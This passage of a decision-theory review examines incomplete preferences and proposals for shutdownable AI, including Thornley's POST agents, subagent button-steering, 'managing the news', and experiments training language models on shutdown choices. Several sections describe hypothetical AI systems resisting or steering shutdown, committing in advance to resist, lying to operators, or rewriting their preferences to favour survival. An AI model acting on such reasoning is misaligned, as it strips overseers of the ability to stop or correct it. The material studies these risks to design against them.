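G1 pseudodominates G2, G2 pseudodominates G3, and G3 pseudodominates G1. In each comparison, the first option yields A+ and the second yields A in one state, and the agent has a preference gap between their outcomes in the other two states. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that we must reject the stronger principle if gaps of this kind are rational.

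An agent with preference gaps has good reason to reject the pseudodominance principle, because the principle would give it circular preferences, which are much easier to exploit than gaps. Someone who thinks gaps are irrational could blame them for the circle, since with complete preferences pseudodominance is the same as dominance and no circle arises. But the principle was supposed to show an agent with gaps that it was losing something by its own standards, so the case for the principle can't assume that gaps are irrational.

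### Love and money

Thornley gives an example to show why an agent might reasonably keep A even when trading it pseudodominates keeping it. You care about love and money and are choosing between careers, each scored on both. You are not sure exactly how to weigh love against money, so you use two sets of weights, one giving love 0.4 and money 0.6 and the other reversing them. You prefer one career to another only if it does at least as well on both sets of weights and better on at least one.

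A is a career in accounting, A+ is the same career with slightly better pay, and B is a career in music. Suppose that if you give up A for B, there is a 50% chance that you will get an offer of A+, and that you would accept it with probability 0.2. Giving up A then leads to A+ with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9:

| Option | Love | Money | Weighted towards money | Weighted towards love |
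|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% chance of A+, 90% chance of B | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

Thornley gives the lottery's expected money score as 0.11, but it should be 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. The correction doesn't affect his conclusion. A does better when you give more weight to money, and the lottery does when you give more to love, so you have a preference gap between them.

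The gap remains even if you would be certain to accept A+. You would then have an even chance of A+ or B, and that gamble scores 5.3 and 5.2, compared with 6 and 4 for A. You would prefer to give up A only if the chance of getting A+ rose above about 77%. Below that, keeping A protects you from a badly paid music career, and you care about that even though you have no overall preference between music and accounting.

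The commenter was not convinced by this sort of example, arguing that any agent with limited precision will have some small gaps and would do better by its own standards if it could weigh its options more exactly. Thornley answered that some agents may have gaps because they haven't worked out the right completion, but for others there may be no right completion to find, in which case more exact weights would not be an improvement.

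### Opaque boxes and hard games

Philosophers had already been debating how agents with preference gaps should choose between lotteries. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes a game with two opaque boxes. Someone tosses a coin out of your sight to decide which box holds A and which holds B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box while you watch. You have a preference gap between A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not close it. Hare asks whether you must take the right-hand box.

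If you could look inside, you would be choosing either between A with a dollar and B, or between B with a dollar and A, and you would have no preference in either case. This suggests that you may take either box. But both boxes give you an even chance of A or B, and only one comes with a dollar. Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism, on which you may choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of your preferences. Every completion favors the box with the dollar, so under prospectism you must take it. A planner that compares lotteries as Thornley describes would take it too.

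Bales and colleagues disagree. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits any option whose result is no worse than the alternatives in every state, so you may leave the dollar behind. They object that Hare's verdict depends too much on the exact odds. If someone used a die instead of a coin, so that A had only a one in six chance of being in the right-hand box, prospectism would permit you to take either box, although the dollar would still be there.

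Competitiveness can't support the case for completion, because it only permits choices. It lets John and David accept anchovy but doesn't require them to. Bales and colleagues also find a stronger version plausible, which requires an agent to choose a competitive option whenever there is one. With two options, this gives the same verdicts as pseudodominance. To support it, they compare A+ for certain with a gamble that gives A in one state and B in another, and they think you must take A+. But they set out to defend only the weaker principle, and the circles above count against the stronger one. Thornley's career example also conflicts with their verdict on the gamble. If the states are equally likely, A+ scores 6.6 on one set of weights and 4.4 on the other, while the gamble scores 5 on both, so you may choose either.

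Francis and Gustafsson reject even the weaker principle. They consider someone with a preference gap between being a lawyer, which pays better, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling. This person can choose between two gambles in which a coin toss decides the career. The gambles assign the careers to opposite sides of the coin, and only one adds a dollar. Both offer the same expected fulfillment, but the one with the dollar offers more expected money. Francis and Gustafsson think this is reason enough to prefer it, even though the person will have no preference between the two results whichever way the coin lands.

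In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) raises another problem for Competitiveness. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks, and neither seeks nor avoids risk. She can choose between two games, each decided by a fair coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. On average, she would break even in the matchstick game and gain one marble in the marble game, so it seems she should prefer the marble game. But she has a preference gap between losing four matchsticks and losing two marbles, and another between gaining four matchsticks and gaining four marbles, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the matchstick game.

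Lederman's main puzzle, the Hard Game, is a problem for planners too. On heads, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. On tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She has a preference gap between each result and what she has now, but on average the game gives her an extra marble and an extra matchstick. An agent that compares lotteries by their expected utility under each of its utility functions will prefer to play, even though it prefers neither possible result to not playing. Lederman finds this hard to explain and is drawn to Negative Dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer at least one of its prizes to one of the other's. Accepting this principle means giving up Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Another way out, which he calls the "nuclear option", is to deny that incomplete preferences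 are rational.

Lederman shows that an agent can give up Independence and still prefer any gamble that gives it better chances of results it prefers. That preference is enough for the planner in the waiter example to reject the default, because the contract with q = 0.4 only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Contracts with other values of q also change the chance of anchovy, so whether the agent should prefer them to the default depends on how it ought to compare gambles when it has preference gaps between some of their results.

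## Whether keeping to a plan already completes the preferences

A planner that swaps A for B in the worsened-A sequence will then refuse A−, although it has no preference between A− and B. Wentworth suspected that such an agent does complete its preferences, at the start. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he described Petersen's agent as somehow picking a plan and then behaving as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody can tell in advance which completion it will act on, but he didn't see why that should matter.

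Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean the shrinking of the set of options that an agent with preference gaps may still choose over repeated choices. Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule "frontloads all the trammelling". Thornley partly agreed in a comment on Wentworth's later post, *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He accepted that agents that stick to their plans act as if they had completed their preferences when they face money pumps, but he doubted that this would do any harm.

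### What the agent chose and what it could have chosen

Petersen replied that an agent's preferences may permit several options without requiring any of them, and that we can't infer from the option it chooses what else it could have chosen. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference for hay over water.

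Suppose an agent chooses from A, A+ and B, and has a preference gap between B and each of the others. It may take A+ or B. If it takes B, we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, since it might take A+ next time. Petersen added that a similar argument rules out indifference. We can construct one by adding a second choice, from A+, B and B+, where B+ is a slightly better version of B and the agent has no preference between A+ and B+. If the agent takes B the first time and A+ the second, a complete ranking would have to put B at least as high as A+, and A+ at least as high as B+. But the agent prefers B+ to B, so no complete ranking fits both choices.

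If the agent tosses a fair coin for each choice, it will make this pair of choices one time in four. Each of the other three pairs fits some complete ranking, so an observer could easily miss the gap.

The example works only if the agent treats the two choices separately. Suppose it knows beforehand that a fair coin toss will decide which set it chooses from. Taking B from the first set and A+ from the second would give it an even chance of B or A+. Taking A+ from the first and B+ from the second would give it an even chance of A+ or B+, which it prefers. A planner that compares lotteries therefore rules out the one pair of choices that would have revealed its gap. If the coin is biased, it can still do better by randomizing so that its chance of A+ stays the same, as in Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

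So Wentworth is right that if an agent's plan is efficient and covers everything it expects to face, some weighted sum of its utility functions fits the whole plan. Petersen is right that the agent could have adopted a plan that fits a different weighted sum, and that it would still have had several acceptable plans if someone had slightly improved one of them. An agent with a complete ranking passes that test only if it is not indifferent between its best plans, in which case it has only one acceptable plan to begin with. Which point matters more depends on whether we care about what the agent was free to do or about what it does.

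### When new options appear

A plan can't settle choices the agent never imagined. Petersen therefore considers an agent that thinks it has reached the end of a sequence of choices and then discovers another.

If the new choice involves only results the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. For example, an agent that has swapped A for B may unexpectedly get a chance to swap back. Both options were acceptable at the start, so it can still take either.

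Unforeseen events can cause trammelling. Suppose an agent with B could have had A, which it prefers to A−, and is unexpectedly offered A− in exchange for B. It must keep B, because it could have had A. If it had foreseen the offer, it would have refused A− as part of a plan it was free not to adopt. Since it didn't, the offer forces it to choose B over A−, despite the preference gap between them.

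Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. If the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then the agent may always choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are classes, whatever surprises occur. These are the best options in each class. For example, suppose each option consists of a shutdown time and a number of coins, and the agent can compare two options only if their shutdown times are the same. Surprises may stop it from settling for a few coins, but it will still be free to choose between the most coins at one shutdown time and the most at another.

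The guarantee doesn't help an agent that can no longer reach the best options. After swapping A for B, the agent in the example would still be free to choose either A or B if both were available, but A is gone and the agent has to refuse A−.

The proof also requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps fail this condition. Thornley, for example, has a gap between mint and pistachio ice cream, but he can compare both with mint that has raisins in it. The bound therefore doesn't cover gaps like his, but it does cover the gaps he wants to train into artificial agents, which no improvement or worsening of either option could close.

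Petersen also has to assume that preferences are transitive, which the planning theorems did not require. Without transitivity, a surprise can leave the agent with a dominated result even if none of the new options is better than those it already knew about. The results do not cover sequences that contain both surprises and chance events, although Petersen doubts that including them would change much. For sequences the agent foresees, the argument against trammelling rests on the distinction between permitted and chosen options, and Petersen notes that it is conceptual rather than formal.

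### Two subagents and a shutdown button

Wentworth cared about what the agent does because he was thinking about the shutdown problem. People want an AI system to work well while it runs, and to leave them free to decide whether to press its shutdown button. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that this behavior already implies a preference gap. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the button, with A2 better than A1, and let B be an outcome in which someone does. The system should spend resources to turn A1 into A2, but nothing to move between B and either of them. Indifference can't explain this pattern, just as it couldn't with bowling and the two picnics.

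But the system may be able to get from A1 to A2 by way of B. In one commenter's example, put in this notation, the chances are 40% for A1, 10% for A2 and 50% for B. By causing some presses and preventing others, the system could change these to 10% for A1, 40% for A2 and 50% for B. It prefers the new odds, and the chance that someone presses the button hasn't changed. When another commenter asked why this would be bad, the reply was that people want to choose when the button gets pressed, and a system that presses it when they don't want it pressed, and stops them when they do, takes that choice away.

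In the exchange with Petersen, Wentworth described such a system as a committee of two. One subagent prefers every outcome where the button is pressed to every outcome where it isn't, cares which pressed outcome it gets, and is indifferent among the unpressed ones. The other does the reverse. Wentworth worried that the two would trade influence over the button.

To see how the trade could work, suppose there are two equally likely situations. In the first, pressing the button would lead to a good pressed outcome and leaving it alone would lead to a poor unpressed one. In the second, pressing would lead to a poor pressed outcome and leaving it alone to a good unpressed one. The subagents' utilities are:

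| Subagent | First situation, pressed | First situation, unpressed | Second situation, pressed | Second situation, unpressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks pressed first | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranks unpressed first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If people press the button half the time in each situation, each subagent expects 0.75. If the system ensures that people press the button in the first situation but not in the second, each subagent expects 1. The overall chance of a press is 50% either way.

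The system therefore has to choose between missing a gain and steering the button. Adding more subagents doesn't help, because steering only replaces poor pressed outcomes with good ones and poor unpressed outcomes with good ones, which is an improvement under every completion of the system's preferences. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the subagents are real.

Petersen argued in a short reply that the agent would keep its preference gaps, because it would always lack a preference between several relevant options and would not try to shift probability from one to another. Wentworth suggested testing this on a case in which the agent can commit in advance and randomize. The example above is a simple case of that kind, and it supports Wentworth. As Petersen says, the system has no preference for making a press more or less likely overall, but a rule that excludes dominated plans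 will still make it steer outcomes.

### A rule against paying to change the odds

Wentworth also worried that an agent that picks at random across its gaps might leave it to chance whether to resist shutdown. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this. Thornley sets them out in the 2025 paper on POST-agency (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

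Outside training, agents choose between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give a nonzero chance to exactly the same trajectory lengths. He expects every choice a competent agent makes to be between same-length lotteries, including the choice whether to resist shutdown. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never change its mind by the usual method of updating on evidence, however strong the evidence.

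Thornley then adds a rule against costly shifts. If an agent lacks a preference between several lotteries, it will prefer not to pay to make some of them more likely and others less likely. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your free flavor by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavors. The server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse, and he expects competent agents to refuse similar offers. He also expects training to teach the rule, since a coffee-fetching robot that paid the barista to hand it one of two identical cups would waste its user's money.

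Applying the rule to trajectories of different lengths gives a condition that Thornley calls Neutrality. The agent chooses between two same-length lotteries by comparing what they give it at each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. If it likes the first lottery at least as well at every length and prefers it at some length, it always chooses the first.

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down, and it can allow this or resist. Resisting uses up resources that would have made one paperclip in the first step, but it makes a second step much more likely:

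| | One step | Two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting would, whether the agent runs for one step or two. Thornley argues that the same is true of most ways of resisting, since resistance nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

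The rule against costly shifts forbids some choices that unanimity among utility functions would permit. One completion of the agent's preferences ranks options only by the number of paperclips, and so ranks resisting shutdown above allowing it. Another assigns such low utility to long lives that it ranks allowing shutdown higher. A committee containing both would have a preference gap between the two options, and maximality would permit it to resist. POST alone therefore doesn't make an agent allow shutdown, and the rule against costly shifts is also needed.

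### Complete preferences after all

Neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn $1 in the first step and nothing in the second, or nothing in the first and $3 in the second. The first option is better if the agent runs for one step, and the second is better if it runs for two. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. The agent works out each option's expected utility at each possible length, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest sum. Here the sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second option. In the paperclip example, the sums are 4 for allowing and 2 for resisting.

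Adding utilities from lives of different lengths requires a common scale. The designers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between lotteries. For example, given an even chance of a short or a long life, they can train it not to care whether it earns an extra dollar in the short life or the long one. They also have to train it to prefer either lottery once that lottery is slightly improved, so that its lack of preference is indifference rather than another preference gap.

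Under Neutrality+, an agent compares any two same-length lotteries by a single number. If a competent agent faces only same-length lotteries in deployment, its preferences over all the options it meets there are complete, as Thornley says. Its preference gaps are between lotteries of different lengths, which it meets only in training. Those gaps are meant to train it to ignore the odds of shutdown in deployment.

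Wentworth was therefore right to expect an agent that acts on a complete ranking, but a complete ranking does not by itself make an agent resist shutdown. Resistance depends on whether the ranking takes account of how the agent's choices affect its chances of survival. The Neutrality+ ranking ignores these effects, so it isn't an ordinary expected utility ranking.

It violates Independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Thornley gives a case in which a neutral agent prefers X to Y because they are equally good at the shorter length and X is better at the longer one, by 6 to 5. Mixing each equally with a third lottery, Z, reverses the preference. Z always gives the longer length and a total of 1, so mixing it in lowers the average at that length to about 1.8 for X and about 2.8 for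 Y. Y's average falls less because Y makes the longer length more likely than X does.

Agents that violate Independence are vulnerable to money pumps, so a neutral agent may have a new reason to modify its preferences even if its preference gaps give it none. Thornley acknowledges this problem, but he expects self-modification to be difficult for such agents and to have downsides for them, and he thinks people can increase both the difficulty and the downsides.

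### Committing to resist before the news arrives

In his comment under Wentworth's post, Thornley argued that trammelling can't make his agents resist shutdown. Trammelling turns gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse existing preferences, and his agents already prefer allowing shutdown to any costly form of resistance.

This answer doesn't cover the two-situation example above. If "pressed" and "unpressed" stand for two lengths, the system always gets a good outcome at each length by steering the button, but only half the time without steering. Under Neutrality, it should therefore commit to steering, provided that the commitment has no downside.

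Thornley calls this problem "managing the news". In his example, an agent that earns money for its user will soon learn from a coin toss whether a profitable opportunity lies ahead. If one does, people will probably shut the agent down before it can earn the money. Before it learns the result, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good. A longer life is then better news about earnings, so the expected total at the longer length rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, while the total at the shorter length stays at $2. A neutral agent builds the robot if doing so is free.

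Thornley replies that commitments have costs, and that the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. But if a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ still favors building the robot at any price below about 42 cents. He also expects the agent to commit itself in the cheapest way available, because an agent that ignores its chances of survival won't pay extra for secrecy. The commitment will therefore often be easy to spot, and people could shut the agent down before the robot was of any use.

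Once the news has arrived, a neutral agent has no reason to give anything up in order to resist, so it can manage the news only if it can bind itself. This is a problem for a proposal that relies on agents keeping to their plans. To protect its gaps, an agent needs to keep to a plan only when it has no preference between continuing and stopping. But an agent that manages the news by giving something up would have to carry out its plan even after coming to prefer stopping. Designers would want an agent that keeps to its plans in the first case but not in the second.

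The distinction gives less protection if the agent gives up nothing by steering when the time comes, since it would then have no preference against carrying out its plan. A commenter under Wentworth's post thought that such opportunities might be common. An AI system may have spare computing capacity and nothing better to do with it than seize the button, or lying to its operators may take less effort than gathering true data.

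### Whether the gaps are worth having

Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it survives to the next step. It has a 99% chance of surviving if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals because it earns $1 more by stealing whether or not it survives. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike stealing.

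Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this sort of loss too great. He compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad adds that when an agent is neutral between a short and a long life, its loss grows without limit as the good it could do in the long one increases.

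Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it isn't failing by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality well, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint that people lose useful work. Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent with any concern for what people want could respond to it.

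Others have looked for solutions without gaps between lengths. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown, without penalty. For each action, the agent gets a reward equal to what it predicts the action would have achieved if it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent therefore gains nothing by refusing, or by giving something up to prevent a request. But neither Hudson's method nor Thornley's strictly discourages the agent from preventing requests when it can do so without giving anything up.

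In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that an AI assistant needs to allow for gaps in the preferences of the person it serves, because someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time and appear irrational. They handle shutdown by giving the instruction to shut down strict priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. This doesn't require the assistant to have a preference gap between long and short lives.

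An advantage of Thornley's proposal is that researchers have begun to train agents to follow it. Their method lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents moving around a grid learned to do this while still pursuing their goals effectively at each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026).

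*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also tested the models on a kind of choice that the training had not covered, in which a model could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. The models did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain. As Thornley had predicted, training models to choose randomly between lengths also made them less willing to give something up for one length over another, but they still sometimes did.

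## Completion that is permitted but not preferred

If an agent can avoid dominated plans by planning ahead, it may have no reason to complete its preferences. But that alone doesn't give it a reason to keep its gaps. When it gets the chance to adopt a completion, it may prefer to, prefer not to, or lack a preference. Wentworth and Lorell argue that it will prefer to. Thornley's shutdown proposal would be safest if the agent preferred not to.

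In the waiter example, each of the three strict pizza rankings raised one man's expected utility and lowered the other's. A single agent with both men's utility functions would therefore have a preference gap between adopting any one of those rankings and keeping its vetoes.

### What an agent does if it has no preference about completing

Under the status-quo rule, this agent keeps its gaps because one of its utility functions always ranks completing its preferences lower. Thornley's objection that a diner opening a menu has no status quo doesn't apply here, since the status quo for an agent deciding whether to rewrite its preferences is always its current preferences.

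Maximality permits the agent to complete its preferences, and if it chooses at random, it will eventually do so by accident. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each opportunity has less than one chance in a thousand of still having its gap after ten opportunities. Even with only a 1% chance of completing its preferences at each opportunity, it has a 37% chance of keeping the gap through 100 opportunities and less than a 1% chance of keeping it through 500. It is also unlikely to reopen a gap it has closed, because once it prefers A to B, it doesn't want to sometimes choose B over A.

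Completion that is permitted but not preferred is awkward for Thornley, who defines a lack of preference as a disposition to choose at random. An agent that has no preference about whether to complete its preferences will then sometimes complete them. Thornley has considered a mixed rule, under which the agent keeps what it has if that is acceptable and otherwise picks at random. For his purposes, the agent would have to use this rule to keep its existing preferences but still choose randomly between long and short lives.

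Gaps might also close as the agent learns more. Someone who can't choose between two jobs may form a preference after finding out what each involves. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley accepts that some gaps depend on uncertainty, but points out that you could know everything about the taste and nutritional content of two ice creams and still have a gap between them. He expects his training method to produce gaps that don't depend on uncertainty, because agents can train in environments where they know exactly which trajectory each action leads to.

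### Why agents usually protect their goals

Suppose an agent prefers x to y, and someone offers to reverse that preference. If the agent accepts, it will later choose y when it could have x. It judges this future by its current preferences, so it refuses. Omohundro used this reasoning to argue that AI systems will protect their utility functions.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a formal version. Each action in their model has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also selects the utility function it will have at the next step. In another version of the model, it selects its next policy instead. It can make any change at any time, and its utility depends only on what happens in the world, so it has no built-in dislike of changing itself. They compare three kinds of agent:

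| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Adopts a utility function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident |
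| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present utility function |

In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and no longer cares about chess. A realistic agent foresees that it would play worse afterwards, so it leaves its utility function alone.

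Bill Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that every policy a realistic agent adopts, no matter how it breaks ties, will act optimally by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. This result requires the agent to be perfectly rational, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that it fails for agents whose rationality is limited.

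An agent with a single utility function has no preference gaps, but it can have ties. If two chess moves are equally good, a realistic agent may rewrite itself so that it always plays the first. The theorem permits this change because the agent loses no utility. It guarantees only that the agent will go on doing well by its utility function, so the way the agent chooses between equally good moves may change.

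### Why this protection fails for gaps

An agent with a gap between A and B can change how it chooses between them without doing anything it disprefers. If it adopts a completion that ranks A above B, it will always choose A, which it was already free to do.

The same is true of any completion when the agent knows what each option will lead to. A completion keeps every preference the agent already had. If the agent preferred Y to X before completing its preferences, it still prefers Y afterwards, so it will not choose X when Y is available.

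Thornley conceded in his 2023 contest entry that goal preservation gives agents no reason to keep their gaps, and he called this a serious limitation of his proposal. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he adds that the danger of completion is greater because completion, like planning ahead, lets agents avoid dominated plans.

Thornley's 2025 paper relies on resolute choice, which lets an agent keep its preference gaps without being exploited. But this does not show that the agent will keep them. An agent with no reason to complete its preferences may still complete them if it has no reason not to.

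Everitt and colleagues use "harmless" to mean harmless by the agent's original utility function. A designer who relies on the gaps may not consider such a change harmless. If an agent closes its gap between short and long lives by ranking long ones higher, it may start to resist shutdown, even though it has done nothing its earlier preferences ruled out.

Everitt and colleagues describe a related problem with exploration. Designers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it will learn more about its environment. This usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Thornley's agents don't do worse by their own preferences when they choose at random between long and short lives, so they have less reason to stop, but they may also have no reason to continue.

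### Whether risk gives a reason to keep gaps

The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson has argued that agents will often prefer to keep their gaps. Turning a gap into a preference may change how an agent chooses between other options, and some of those choices may look bad by its present preferences. Thornley wrote in 2023 that a short version of the argument had not convinced him, but he had not yet read the longer one.

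An agent can fill its gaps badly if it overlooks gambles. Take Aumann's drinks again, with coffee worth 0 and tea worth 10 on both utility functions, and cocoa worth 6 on one and 4 on the other. The agent has no gaps between the drinks, only between cocoa and some gambles on coffee or tea. Suppose it fills these by setting cocoa at 9. It still ranks tea first, cocoa second and coffee third. But a gamble with a 20% chance of coffee and an 80% chance of tea is worth 8, so the agent will choose cocoa over it, even though both of its original utility functions rank the gamble higher.

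An agent that foresees this has a reason not to set cocoa at 9, but no such reason not to set it at 5 or anywhere else between 4 and 6. Setting it at 9 overturns preferences the agent already had between cocoa and certain gambles, so it isn't really a completion.

The argument is more promising when the agent can pay to change the odds. Thornley's barista is equally likely to hand the agent the left or the right cup, and a bribe would raise the chance of the left cup to 0.9. Suppose now that the cups hold different coffees, A on the left and B on the right, and the agent has a preference gap between them. If it follows the rule against costly shifts, it prefers not to pay the bribe. But if it filled the gap by ranking A far enough above B, it would pay when offered the choice. Since it currently prefers not to pay, it has a reason to keep the gap, provided it might face such a choice.

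This reason depends on the rule, which doesn't follow from having a gap. Nor does it follow from the use of sets of utility functions, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes as the dominant approach. Suppose one subagent values A at 10 and B at 0, the other does the reverse, and each unit of money is worth one unit of utility to both. The bribe costs 1:

| What the agent does | Subagent that favors A | Subagent that favors B |
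|---|---|---|
| Keeps even odds | 5 | 5 |
| Pays 1 for a 0.9 chance of A | 8 | 0 |
| Pays another 1 to return to even odds | 3 | 3 |

The subagent that favors A would pay, since paying raises its expected utility from 5 to 8, but the other would refuse. By the unanimity test, the agent has a preference gap between paying and not paying. If it completes its preferences and then pays, it does something its present preferences permit.

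The agent might not pay the bribe after completing its preferences. If its new utility function is a weighted sum of the two old ones, it ranks A above B whenever the first subagent's weight is more than 0.5, but it pays only if that weight is more than 0.625. Between those two weights, it prefers A too weakly to pay 1 for better odds.

A weighted sum with positive weights respects unanimity between gambles, so the argument about results that are certain also applies to risky ones. An agent that judges gambles by unanimity alone has no reason to expect that completing its preferences this way will lead it to choose something it now disprefers.

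The last row of the table gives an agent with gaps some reason to be careful about paying to change the odds. If it pays to move towards A and then pays again to move back, both subagents end up worse off than if it had never paid. It can avoid this by planning ahead, by following the rule against costly shifts, or by completing its preferences, since an agent that ranks A above B would not pay to move back towards B. So the danger of paying twice doesn't favor keeping the gap.

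An agent that does have the rule might still complete its preferences in a limited way. It could always choose A when offered A or B for certain, but refuse to give anything up to make A more likely. Thornley has raised the possibility that reliably choosing an option might not lead an agent to make such sacrifices for it, but he leaves the matter open. The rule gives no reason to avoid this change. The change might also do little harm, because if a competent agent never treats any time of shutdown as impossible, it never gets to choose between a certain short life and a certain long one.

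### The cost of rewriting preferences

*The Shutdown Problem* also suggests that agents may keep their preference gaps because rewriting preferences takes resources. If an agent were indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them as they are, it would prefer to leave them if completing them took any resources. But if it has a preference gap between the two options, it may still lack a preference when completion takes few resources.

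Suppose the agent in the table has even odds of getting A or B, but can pay 1 to rewrite itself so that it always chooses A. If it does, the subagent that favors A expects 9 instead of 5, and the other expects −1 instead of 5. So even with the payment, the agent still has a preference gap between rewriting itself and staying as it is.

Thornley's argument therefore relies on a stronger principle, Timestep Dominance. This is an earlier principle related to Neutrality that likewise ignores the odds of shutdown and compares options by their expected total utility at each possible time of shutdown.

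For example, suppose an agent will earn $10 if it runs for one step and $30 if it runs for two, and both are equally likely. It can spend $1 in the first step to rewrite itself so that it prefers longer lives, after which it will raise the chance of a second step to 90% at no further cost:

| | One step | Two steps | Overall expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| Rewrite | $9 | $29 | $27 |

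An agent that maximized its expected earnings would rewrite itself, but one that satisfies Timestep Dominance keeps its preference gap because that earns it $1 more whether it runs for one step or two.

Thornley assumes here that closing a gap between lives of different lengths can't raise the agent's expected utility at any one length. This assumption may fail when the agent can manage the news, that is, make its own survival evidence of good prospects. It could do this by building a robot that resists shutdown only when a profitable opportunity lies ahead, but it might instead rewrite itself to care about its total earnings. It would then try hardest to survive when it had most to gain, so surviving to the longer length would be evidence that the opportunity had come. Expected earnings at that length could therefore rise by more than the cost of rewriting, in which case Timestep Dominance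 would no longer rule out the change.

The argument also doesn't cover changes that leave the agent's earnings the same at every length. A designer can try to make self-modification reduce those earnings, but an agent that finds a way to modify itself without losing any would again have no preference about whether to complete its preferences.

### Training agents to keep their preferences

In his contest entry, Thornley considered training an agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake. Designers could train it in a wide range of environments and penalize it for changing its preferences, hoping it would learn a general preference for keeping them. This would give the agent a reason to keep its gaps even when it would lose nothing by completing its preferences. But Thornley wrote that he wouldn't want to rely on this approach.

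*The Shutdown Problem* raises a similar doubt about training agents to repair a broken shutdown button. Suppose a repair requires connecting ten wires, but the agent learns an impulse that it can satisfy by connecting nine. It will seem to have learned the right goal but will leave the button broken. An agent trained to keep its preferences might likewise learn only to avoid the kinds of self-modification that its designers penalized.

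According to Everitt and colleagues, an advantage of their result is that designers don't need to penalize self-modification. Some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster and behave in essentially the same way, and it may be hard to allow only those. But their result doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its preference gaps, so a designer who wants to preserve them may still need the penalty.

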